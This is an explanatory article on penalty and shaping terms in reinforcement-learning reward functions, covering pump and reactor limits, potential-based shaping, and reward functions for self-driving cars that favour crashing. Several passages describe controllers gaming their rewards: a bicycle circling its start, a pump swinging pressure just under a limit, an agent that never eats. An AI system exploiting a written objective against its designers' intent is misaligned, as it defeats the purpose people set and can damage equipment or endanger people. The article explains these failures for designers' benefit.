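# Penalties for breaking limits in reinforcement learning, and what happens when they do not match the physical system

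## Rewards, limits and penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. The controller acts, a formula scores the result, and training adjusts the controller to increase its total score. Engineers use reinforcement learning for robots, vehicles and chemical plants, and nearly all of these systems have physical limits, such as a motor's maximum torque, a reactor's maximum temperature or a battery's minimum charge. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, observe that almost any physical system can destroy or degrade itself and its surroundings, so a controller that ignores the limits is of little use even if it scores well.

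A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the controller breaks a limit. Much of the training happens in a simulator, because trial and error on a real machine is slow and expensive. The simulator often leaves out the damage a real violation would do, so the penalty has to stand in for it, and someone has to choose the penalty's size.

Some vocabulary first. A *policy* is the rule by which a controller chooses its action from what it observes. The *reward function* is the formula that scores each step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, written γ, between 0 and 1. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the aim of training as the highest expected discounted return, which in symbols is

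maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state of the system at step t, aₜ is the action, r is the reward, and E stands for the average over many runs. A small γ makes the controller concentrate on immediate rewards, and a γ close to 1 makes the distant future count. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value.

If the reward never exceeds R, the return can't exceed R/(1 − γ), a bound that *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its preliminaries. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 100.

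Suppose a pump earns 1 per step at normal pressure and 1.5 per step above its pressure limit, because it moves more water there. Running forever at normal pressure gives a return of 100, and running forever above the limit gives 150. The reward function does not account for the limit, so training will settle on the higher pressure.

### Charging for a broken limit

To bring the limit in, the designer writes a *cost*, c, a number recording how badly a step breaks the limit. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, contains both of the usual kinds. Its speed limits carry a flat cost on every step above the limit, whatever the excess, while its height limits carry a cost that grows as the machine rises further past the threshold. For the pump a flat cost will do: 1 on any step above the pressure limit and 0 otherwise. The designer multiplies the cost by a *penalty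 weight*, λ, and subtracts the product from the reward:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Suppose the designer sets λ = 0.3. Each step above the limit now earns 1.2, so staying above it forever returns 120, compared with 100 for running safely. The policy therefore does better by breaking the limit, even with the penalty applied at every step. Any weight above 0.5 would have reversed the ranking, because the extra pressure adds only 0.5 to the reward per step.

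The method is popular because it takes one line of code in the reward function and the result is still an ordinary reward, which any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning generally, but they acknowledge that standard training software can work directly on a penalised objective and that each training step takes about as much computation as it would with no constraint. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, describe penalty terms as current practice for keeping a controller away from harmful actions, such as applying extremely large torques on a robot. Penalties are also used outside machine control. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*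 (2025) cites bridge-repair planners that lose a fixed amount of reward for overspending. It calls this the simplest approach to a constraint, but warns that it guarantees nothing if the designer tunes the penalty badly.

In a typical example from process control, a penalty made a controller much less likely to break a temperature limit. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of simulated chemical plants for testing learned controllers. One of the plants is a stirred tank in which substance A turns into substance B while cooling water carries off heat. The controller sets the temperature of the cooling water, and its reward falls as the concentration of A moves away from a target. To keep the tank between 321 and 327 kelvin, the researchers subtracted from the reward λ times the amount by which the temperature left that band, with λ = 1. They trained one controller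 with the penalty and another without it, using the same algorithm. The unpenalised controller overshot the band when the target concentration changed, and its violation probability was 0.0727, compared with 0.0003 for the penalised controller.

(The paper defines that probability as the share of runs containing a violation, which is hard to square with the 50 runs that it plots. One bad step out of 3,000, that is 50 runs of 60 steps, would give 0.0003, and 218 bad steps would give 0.0727. The figures probably count steps.)

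The penalised controller also tracked the concentration slightly worse than a reference controller that had perfect knowledge of the simulator and never left the band. The researchers took the gap to mean that their controller was more cautious than it needed to be. A weight chosen by a simple rule, to count temperature and tracking equally, removed nearly all the violations with little loss of performance, which helps explain why engineers try penalties first.

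### Setting a budget instead of a price

The main alternative keeps the cost out of the reward. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a control problem that asks for the highest return among those policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget, d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

(A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The designer now states how much violation is acceptable, and the algorithm determines how heavily to weigh violation against reward. Many algorithms for this problem use a weight like λ internally, but they adjust it during training until the policy keeps violation within the acceptable amount.

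For the pump, d = 0 forbids high pressure. With a budget of 10, the pump can run above its limit for the first ten steps and at normal pressure from then on, for a discounted cost of about 9.6 and a return of about 105. No fixed penalty will reliably produce this policy. The pump always runs over the limit if λ is below 0.5 and never does if λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every policy returns 100, so training does not favour any of them.

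Ramirez and colleagues prove a stronger version of this with an example in which no penalty weight gives the right answer. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. If a penalty with weight c replaces the condition, the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. For any weight below 1, the solution is then π/2, which breaks the original condition. For any weight above 1, it is 0, which satisfies the condition with room to spare but makes cos x as large as possible.

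Their broader objection is that a weight, unlike a budget, doesn't state a limit that anyone can check against the finished controller. It sets only the rate at which reward is traded against cost. Relaxing a budget is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight relaxes the requirement just as surely but looks like routine tuning. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences, where the designer wants a trade-off. They also exempt the classical methods that penalize only the excess over a stated level. The pump with a budget of zero falls under that exemption because every unit of cost is an excess, and any λ above 0.5 gives exactly the policy that the constraint requires.

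The shape of the penalty also matters. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy training, smooth penalties such as the square of the excess typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink at the limit can match it at a finite weight, given some further conditions. Suppose the pump's operator chooses the excess pressure x, and each unit of excess adds 0.5 to the reward. With a penalty of λx, the best x is zero once λ exceeds 0.5, because any excess then loses more than it gains. With a penalty of λx², the best x is 0.25/λ, which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, because close to the limit the penalty is smaller than the gain.

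The constrained formulation doesn't guarantee that the limit holds in every run, because its budget applies to the average cost across runs. A pump controller that stayed within the limit in nine runs out of ten, and exceeded it throughout the tenth, would have an expected cost of 10 and would meet the same budget as the controller that broke the limit for ten steps. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maximum temperature to show that the formulation limits the expected cost over many runs but doesn't rule out any single violation. It adds that chemical plants typically need the limit to hold at every step, during training as well as afterwards.

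### A pump that can burst

So far, the pump has run in a simulator where it cannot burst. Suppose that on the real pump, each step above the limit has a 5% chance of destroying it and ending all future reward. Under the policy that returned 120 in the simulator, the real pump would last twenty steps on average. Each further step of delay would multiply the policy's expected reward by 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 instead of 0.99, so its return would fall to 1.2/(1 − 0.9405), or about 20.

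| Policy | Return if pumps never burst | Return with a 5% chance of bursting |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure | 100 | 100 |
| Above the limit, no penalty | 150 | 25 |
| Above the limit, λ = 0.3 | 120 | 20 |
| Above the limit, λ = 0.6 | 90 | 15 |

In the column without bursts, which policy scores higher depends on the penalty weight. In the column with bursts, safe running scores much higher at every weight, including zero, so a simulator that modelled the burst would have needed no penalty.

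A budget on the cost wouldn't have helped the designer either. The policy with a budget of 10 spends ten steps above the limit. Each step has a 5% chance of losing the pump, so the chance of losing it over ten steps is 40%. Someone who set the budget in a simulator without bursts could not have seen this risk from the returns.

### Price, measurement and consequence

For the broken pump, the penalty was too small, but that diagnosis combines three questions with different remedies: whether the penalty is the right size, whether it measures the right thing, and whether the simulator models what happens when the limit is broken.

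To deter the policy in the simulator, the penalty weight λ only has to exceed 0.5, the extra reward for a step above the limit. To reflect the real harm, it has to be much larger. Each step above the limit carries a 5% chance of losing future reward worth 99 (the 100 from safe running, discounted by one step), which is an expected loss of 4.95. A weight of 0.6 keeps the pump within the limit as long as high pressure earns an extra 0.5. If demand rises on a hot day and high pressure earns an extra 3, the policy will run the pump above the limit until it fails, whereas a weight of 4.95 would still deter it.

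We cannot tell which of these a designer has chosen from the value of λ alone. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight has meaning only in relation to the quantities on either side of it, which may be in different units. If a designer keeps λ = 1 but records a temperature excess in thousandths of a kelvin instead of kelvins, the penalty becomes a thousand times heavier.

A penalty can fail at any value of λ if the cost is based on the wrong measurement. The pump's cost depends on a pressure reading, which is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the reward uses in place of what the designer cares about, here the survival of the pump. Suppose that rapid swings in pressure crack the casing, and that the policy learns to move more water by swinging the pressure up and down just below the limit. The cost stays at zero, so raising λ has no effect. This would be *reward hacking*, which means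 raising the written reward while doing worse on the intended objective.

These gaps are hard to close because there may be no sensor for the quantity that matters. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a controller on a physical system usually can't observe wear on motors and joints or build-up inside pipes; a pump's falling efficiency shows up only as a system that seems to change its behaviour over time. Lambert and colleagues add that the decisive action may come well before the harm, so a designer who penalises the harmful state has to guess when that action occurs.

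The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and how it behaves on the real system. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues count the absence of consequences for poor actions among the main differences between simulated training and real control. A missing consequence is especially hard to notice because nothing in the simulated results looks wrong. The reactor model in *PC-Gym* has this problem. It consists of two equations, one for concentration and one for temperature, and neither represents any damage at 328 kelvin. The drop from 0.0727 to 0.0003 is therefore good evidence that the penalty was large enough for that simulator, but it doesn't show what a hot reactor would do to its vessel.

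Another experiment on the same simulated tank shows how much results can change outside the training range. Bloor and colleagues trained two controllers with different algorithms while the temperature of the incoming liquid varied between 330 and 370 kelvin. Within that range the more aggressive controller did better, with an average shortfall from the reference controller of about 77, against 139 for the other. At 375 kelvin, five degrees above the range, it overreacted, causing a large spike in the reactor temperature, and did worse than the other, with a shortfall of 525 against 408. This was a single simulated test at one temperature, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen.

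Adding the burst to the simulator is the most direct fix, but it discourages running over the limit only because a burst is fairly likely. If the chance were below about 0.5% per step, running over the limit would return more than 100 even with bursts in the model and no penalty. That would be the correct choice under this reward, which counts only lost pumping. If a burst also floods a building, someone still has to add the flood to the reward.

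The discount factor also affects whether breaking the limit is worthwhile. Lambert and colleagues warn that the length of time over which a controller plans determines which harms it leaves to others. The pump example illustrates this. With γ = 0.9 in place of 0.99, safe running returns 10, and running over the limit with no penalty returns about 10.3, even counting bursts. A burst now forfeits only 9 in future return, so a 5% risk of one lowers the expected return by 0.45 per step, slightly less than the 0.5 gained from the extra pressure. In that simulator, the original penalty of 0.3 would have been enough to keep the pump within its limit.

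## The bicycle that rode in circles, and shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers add a penalty to change which policy scores highest. They also add *shaping rewards*, which guide learning in addition to the reward for the outcome the designer wants. They hope these will help training find the best policy sooner without changing it. Shaping is tempting when the outcome is rare, because a controller rewarded only for reaching its goal may never reach it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from.

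Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met this problem with a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their controller had to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The goal was 1000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), a later paper on a similar task. A controller that has only just learned to balance will hardly ever reach a goal that far away by chance, so the researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments, they did not penalise it for riding away.

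The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' explanation that the reward function rewarded the circling.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre closer to the goal and 0 for every metre further away (these reward values are made up for illustration). On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer during one half of the lap and 60 metres further away during the other, so each lap earns about 60. Riding 1000 metres straight to the goal earns 1000, once. With no discounting, the bicycle earns more than that after seventeen laps, and it can keep circling.

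Circling at the start isn't the best policy under this reward, because a bicycle that rode most of the way and then circled near the goal would collect nearly all of the 1000 as well as the reward for the laps. Training had probably settled on a loop that earned a reasonably high reward.

This diagnosis suggests subtracting as much for each metre of retreat as the reward adds for each metre of progress. A lap then earns 60 and loses 60. Klassen illustrates the fault and its repair with four positions in a row, leading to a goal. Each step forward or back loses 1, and the last step, into the goal, earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward earns a net 2 and a step back still loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 per round trip, forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, a round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping.

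Another option is to drop the reward and keep only a penalty. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, another set of slides, describes a grid where a move towards the goal scores 0 and any other move scores −1. No loop can earn anything there, but the designer has to know in advance which moves lead to the goal. If someone moves the goal or the designer got the route wrong, the reward favours the wrong moves. Matched rewards and penalties tolerate detours better because they cancel out. If a wall forces the bicycle to ride 50 metres the wrong way, it loses 50 on the way out and regains 50 when it makes up the distance.

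### Shaping by potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the idea of matched payments into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

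where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with F added to the reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

The reason is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over a run of T steps that starts in s₀, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. In a run that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and if the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right does too, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This shifts the returns of all policies that start in s₀ by the same amount, so their ranking cannot change.

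The γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to overlook, but leaving it out can again reward the controller for going in circles. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the controller moves back and forth between a state of potential 0 and a state of potential 10. Without the γ in front of Φ(s′), it gains 10 on the way up and loses 10 on the way down, but the loss comes a step later and is discounted to 9, so each round trip gains 1. With the γ in place, it gains 9 and then loses 10, which is also discounted to 9, so the round trip gains nothing.

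Klassen gives a second proof using the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as the expected reward for the present step plus the discounted value of the best action at the next one. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum, and a policy that falls slightly short of it with shaping falls short by the same margin without it.

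The theorem allows any potential, but some help more than others. The ideal potential is the best return that the controller could still obtain from each state. All the optimal values in the shaped problem are then zero, and a mistake immediately produces a loss. Designers don't know those returns before training, so they estimate them. One of the test problems from the 1999 paper, as Klassen describes it, is a grid on which each step gives a reward of -1 and each attempted move goes the intended way with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. A move towards the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress, so the potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

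Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to keep the best policy if the designer knows only that the problem is a Markov decision process. Another kind may still be harmless for a particular machine, but the designer has to know something about the machine to be sure. For example, the penalty for the pump that can burst was harmless at every weight in the table, because safe running always came out far ahead.

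### What must hold where a run ends

In a run that stops, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return. It can change the ranking of two policies if they end in different states, or in the same state at different times. The standard remedy is to set Φ to zero in every *terminal state* (a state that ends the run).

Without discounting, the sum of rewards may not converge, so the proof needs further conditions. Klassen assumes that every policy eventually reaches a single final state, which the system can never leave and which yields no further reward.

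Setting the final potential to zero can give the bicycle a large shaping reward for falling over. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, with no discounting. A bicycle that starts 1000 metres away and rides 100 metres towards the goal has earned 100 in shaping rewards. If it then falls, the run ends and the potential jumps from −900 to 0, so the shaping reward for that step is 900. Its total is 1000, the same as for a bicycle that reaches the goal, so the shaping favours neither outcome, and the original reward has to make falling worse than arriving. A designer who removes the 900 because it looks wrong has in effect added a penalty for falling, and the shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

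Adding a constant to the reward at every step can cause problems for the same reason. Knox notes that this shift is harmless if all runs from a given state have the same length, but most tasks with a goal or a failure state don't meet this condition. If a controller receives a penalty of 1 per step to make it finish sooner, crashing early may give it the smallest total penalty.

### A penalty that cancels itself

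A guarantee that the best policy stays the same appeals to anyone who wants to add a penalty without side effects. Suppose a machine has a hot zone that the designer wants it to avoid. The designer sets Φ = −5 inside the zone and Φ = 0 outside, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Shaping reward, 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|
| Stays outside | 0 |
| Enters the zone | −4.5 |
| Stays inside | +0.5 |
| Leaves the zone | +5 |

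Entering brings a penalty of 4.5, and each further step inside brings a reward of 0.5. If the machine stays inside for ever, these rewards, discounted to the moment of entry, total 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5, which cancels the penalty. If the machine leaves earlier, the reward of 5 for leaving makes up the difference. For instance, if it leaves after ten further steps inside, the discounted rewards are about 2.93 for staying and 1.57 for leaving, which again total 4.5.

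A larger potential doesn't help. With Φ = −500, the machine loses 450 on entry and gets back 50 per step. The same happens with the pump and its pressure limit. If the high-pressure state has a potential of −50 and γ = 0.99, the pump loses 49.5 on its first step above the limit, ninety-nine times the extra 0.5 it earns on that step. Running above the limit forever still returns 150, compared with 100 for safe running. A flat penalty of 0.6 per step, which the pump never gets back, was enough to reverse that ranking.

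Whatever Φ is, a penalty with this guarantee cannot enforce a limit that the original reward leaves out. If the machine gets more of that reward by breaking the limit, the best policy breaks it, and adding the penalty does not change which policy is best.

Shaping can still be useful where the original reward already makes violations a bad choice. In the simulator with bursting pumps, the best policy stayed within the limit without any penalty, but the controller still has to learn this, perhaps after bursting many simulated pumps. The potential gives a large penalty on the first step over the limit and offsets it over hundreds of later steps, so it may steer an untrained controller away from violations early on. The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer violations during training, though.

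Simulated runs usually stop after a fixed number of steps, which can hide the cancellation. If the run stops ten steps after the machine enters the hot zone, and the designer forgets the final term that completes the cancellation, a penalty of 1.57 remains. It acts as a real penalty, but only for being in the zone when the run ends. A controller could spend the whole run inside, leave just before the end, and receive no net penalty.

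Ending the run at the moment of violation doesn't make the penalty effective either. If the hot state is terminal, its potential must be zero, and the shaping penalty for entering it is also zero. Any deterrent then comes from the later reward the controller loses when the run ends.

So a penalty that enforces an otherwise ignored limit has changed the problem, and no theorem about shaping can justify it. The designer has to justify it on other grounds, such as the expected loss from a burst in the pump example. The penalty then belongs in the reward that defines the task. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend writing that reward separately from any shaping and reporting the return under both. They warn that shaping can appear to help by speeding up learning while lowering the best performance that training can reach. A designer who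 looks only at the combined score would miss this.

### What later guarantees cover

Research on shaping often uses the word "safe". Knox and colleagues explain that it refers to a guarantee that the added reward will not harm learning, commonly that the set of optimal policies stays the same. It does not refer to preventing harm to people or property, so a controller trained with "safe" shaping may still overheat its motor on every run if the original reward favours that.

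Knox's slides list several methods with such guarantees. Knox credits Wiewiora with the result that potential-based shaping is equivalent to choosing the learner's starting estimates of each action's value. Setting Φ = −5 in the hot zone is like starting training with the estimates there 5 lower. Experience then overwrites the estimates, which also explains why the penalty doesn't last.

Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to potentials that change during training. The sum still cancels as long as the shaping reward subtracts each potential at the value it had when it was added one step earlier. A designer can therefore improve a poor estimate midway through training, but a changing potential cannot enforce a limit any better than a fixed one.

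Annealing instead lets the designer add any shaping reward that seems helpful and reduce it to zero over the course of training, so that the controller ends up training on the original reward alone. The best policy is guaranteed to be unchanged only once the shaping reward reaches zero. Before then, the shaping may reward any behavior, including riding in circles, and a controller that learns a bad habit early needs enough further training to lose it. If the shaping reward is a penalty for breaking a limit, annealing also removes the deterrent.

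Knox cautions that users of the original theorem often overlook its assumptions, in particular that the learner is tabular, meaning it stores a separate estimate for every state or action. Controllers for real machines mostly use neural networks, in which an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Shaping still leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because the cancelling sum doesn't depend on how the learner stores its estimates. But the theorem doesn't establish which policy a network will reach, and shaping may lead the same network to a different one.

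Many designers never consider these questions. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found shaping in 13 of them.

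## Collision penalties in reward functions for self-driving cars

Most reward functions for self-driving cars include a penalty for collisions, and Knox and colleagues checked whether those penalties were large enough. They gathered 19 papers, including every one they could find on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and chose ten to examine closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a run, so they wrote to the authors for missing details. In one paper, the simulated cars apparently could not collide, which left nine reward functions to test.

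### A parked car and a crash

The test compares the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return of a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that any stakeholder would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash, so the parked car should have the higher return. Seven of the nine reward functions give the higher return to the car that crashes.

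| Task the reward was written for | Crashes halfway | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 |
| Town driving, after imitating human drivers (2018) | 16,900 | 0 |
| Car-racing video game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 |
| Highway (2019) | about 670 | 0 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711 |
| Town driving from camera images (2020) | 599 | 25 |
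| Intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 |

The drive that ends in a crash usually scores higher because the car has already collected so much reward by the time it crashes. In the 2017 reward for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the car receives 1 for every metre of progress. Wrecking it completely subtracts 0.00002, the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The highway reward subtracts more for a crash, 10, but a car at top speed collects that much in a third of a second if the simulator runs at 30 steps per second, as Knox and colleagues assumed.

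Penalties for standing still can also make crashing score better than waiting. The roundabout reward subtracts 1 for every second on the road, to make the car hurry, and 11 for a crash that takes it out of its lane. If something blocks the road permanently, the car loses fewer points by ramming it at once than by waiting for twelve seconds. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite the same fault in rewards that penalise lack of progress, and attribute it to how designers add up separate objectives.

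The simplest reward in the racing game is the car's speed along the track, with no crash penalty. Crashes in the game hurt nobody, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. With the game excluded, six of eight reward functions still fail.

They had to guess some trip lengths and speeds, and often assumed a trip of 1 km. Under the CARLA reward, a moving car earns more than it loses on a trip of any length, so no other guess would have given a parked car the higher total.

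### How many crashes a reward function allows

A reward function can rank staying parked above crashing and still favour dangerous driving. Knox gives an example in which arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function favours driving over staying parked.

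To measure how much risk a reward function allows, Knox and colleagues calculate its *indifference point*. This is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Here G is the return of a whole trip. Above p, driving has the higher expected return, and below it, parking does. Rearranging gives the number of successful trips that make up for one crash:

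p/(1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

A probability per trip is hard to compare with accident statistics, so they convert it to distance. Each crash comes with p/(1 − p) full trips and the half trip that ended in the crash:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose success is worth 100, a crash −50 and parking 0, and the trip is 1 km long. One success makes up for two crashes, so driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability of success is 1/3. If crashes happen halfway through the trip on average, three such trips cover 2 km and include two crashes, or one crash per kilometre. A car that crashes less often than that has a higher expected return from driving than from parking.

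The two reward functions that passed the parked-car test do little better. For the intersection, a success is worth 0.8, so about five successes make up for one crash. The trip is only about 20 metres long, which gives one collision per 0.11 km. For the crowd, a success is worth −31.4 because every time step has a small penalty. About 25 successes make up for one crash, and with 40-metre trips the result is one collision per 1.02 km. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for this case, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and only that value fits the indifference point it reports.)

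For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk teenagers by multiplying police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, a published estimate of the added risk from driving over the legal alcohol limit. This works out at roughly one collision per 2,000 km, compared with one per 75,000 km for sober teenagers. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers. The strictest, designed for crowds, would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do.

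The factor of 2,000 is rough because a 40-metre course full of pedestrians is harder than an ordinary road, and human drivers would also crash more often per kilometre there. The result also depends on how long the parked car goes on losing reward, which Knox and colleagues took to be 120 seconds. If it were 40 seconds, the parked car would lose less reward and the break-even rate would be one collision per 11 km, which is ten times stricter but still far short of one per 2,000 km.

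### What a large enough penalty looks like

If the designer of the 1 km trip will tolerate only one crash per 500,000 km, one crash must cancel out about 500,000 successful trips worth 100 each. Its value must therefore be about −50 million.

A collision penalty of 50 million points seems more reasonable when converted to money than when compared with a reward of 100. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome of a drive in a single currency, which avoids having to invent weights. If 100 points stand for a ride worth $10, then 50 million points stand for $5 million. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death, was $11.6 million in 2020. Most crashes kill nobody, so $5 million per crash is strict, but it is on a scale that regulators already use.

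A very large collision penalty may not reach the learning algorithm at full size. Knox warns about clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of a million is reduced to 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) clips each step's reward to between −20 and 50 to keep training stable, which would reduce a penalty of 50 million to 20.

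Discounting also changes how much a crash counts relative to a successful trip. Knox and colleagues left it out of their calculations because it is unnecessary for a task that ends, but most training algorithms use it. If the 1 km trip takes a minute, at ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, the 100 for arriving is worth only 0.24 at the start, while the −50 for a crash after thirty seconds is worth −2.45. About ten successful trips now offset one crash, so discounting makes the reward stricter, with a break-even rate of one crash per 11 km.

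If the designer instead spreads the 100 evenly along the route, discounting has the opposite effect. The car receives half of it before the crash. Discounted to the start, that half is worth about 15.9, while the crash penalty is still worth −2.45. Without discounting, the two would cancel exactly. Most of the functions in the table reward progress or speed along the way, so they are closer to this case.

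### Would the car refuse to move?

One objection to a huge collision penalty is that the car learns to stay parked. An untrained car crashes constantly, so its best policy is not to drive, and it then never gets the practice it needs to improve.

At the crash rates that researchers report, a large collision penalty can make parking score better than driving. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added a measure of risk to the reward and cut the collision rate in dense simulated traffic to 38.8%, from 61.9% with the simplest version. If all its other trips succeeded and earned 100 each, and parking earned 0, this improved car would score better by parking once the reward for a crash fell below about −158. At −50 million, it would lose an average of about 19 million per trip by driving.

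Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they point out that the algorithm would be right: the car isn't safe enough to drive. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision weight during training. The designer fixes the true weight in advance, starts well below it and increases it as the car improves. With success worth 100 and parking 0, the limits are easy to work out:

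| The car crashes on | Driving still beats parking if a crash is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1 trip in 2 | −100 |
| 1 trip in 10 | −900 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | −99,900 |
| 1 trip in 500,000 | about −50 million |

Gradually changing the weight λ on the collision penalty during training is a form of annealing. Unlike potential-based shaping, it preserves the optimal policy only once λ reaches its true value. The designer chooses that final value beforehand, whereas some other methods adjust λ automatically to meet a budget.

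This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave a demonstration to future work. The last stages seem to require a lot of driving, because a designer needs about 1.5 million trips without a crash to be 95% confident that a car crashes on fewer than one trip in 500,000. If the weight rises before the car is ready, the car may go back to parking.

They also object to using a lenient collision penalty to get the car moving. Whether a given penalty weight discourages crashes or discourages driving depends on how well the car currently drives, so a weight that suits a car early in training will be far too small later on. The true reward is supposed to describe the task, which doesn't change as the car learns.

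### Tuning by trial and error

Researchers may not have noticed that these rewards favour crashing because they designed the rewards by trial and error. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used this method. They wrote a formula, trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until the car drove acceptably.

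Tuning the reward catches faults that show up in the trained car. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, such as cars that go round in circles, and they think tuning had probably removed them. But tuning doesn't show whether the reward favours good driving. A car may drive acceptably only because training stopped before it found worse driving that scores higher, and the designer then has no reason to keep adjusting the reward. Someone else may later use the same reward with a better algorithm, a longer training run or different traffic, which could expose the problem.

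Eight of the ten papers examined closely used reward shaping, and only three of those eight reported the return. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a car that crashes often failed to learn to maximize its reward or earned a high return despite crashing.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the practice outside driving. Of 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored one point for each time step on which it wasn't hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step. The experts chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward.

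Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward, so it worked well with their own algorithm or settings but worse with others. One tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a particular algorithm, then chose a different reward that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted.

Knox describes a participant who ranked the four possible conditions and gave each a reward: 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. With these values, an agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking collects a steady positive reward. Suppose the food is 15 steps away. If the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, which earns about 10. It then loses 15 walking back hungry and thirsty. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water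 and never eat.

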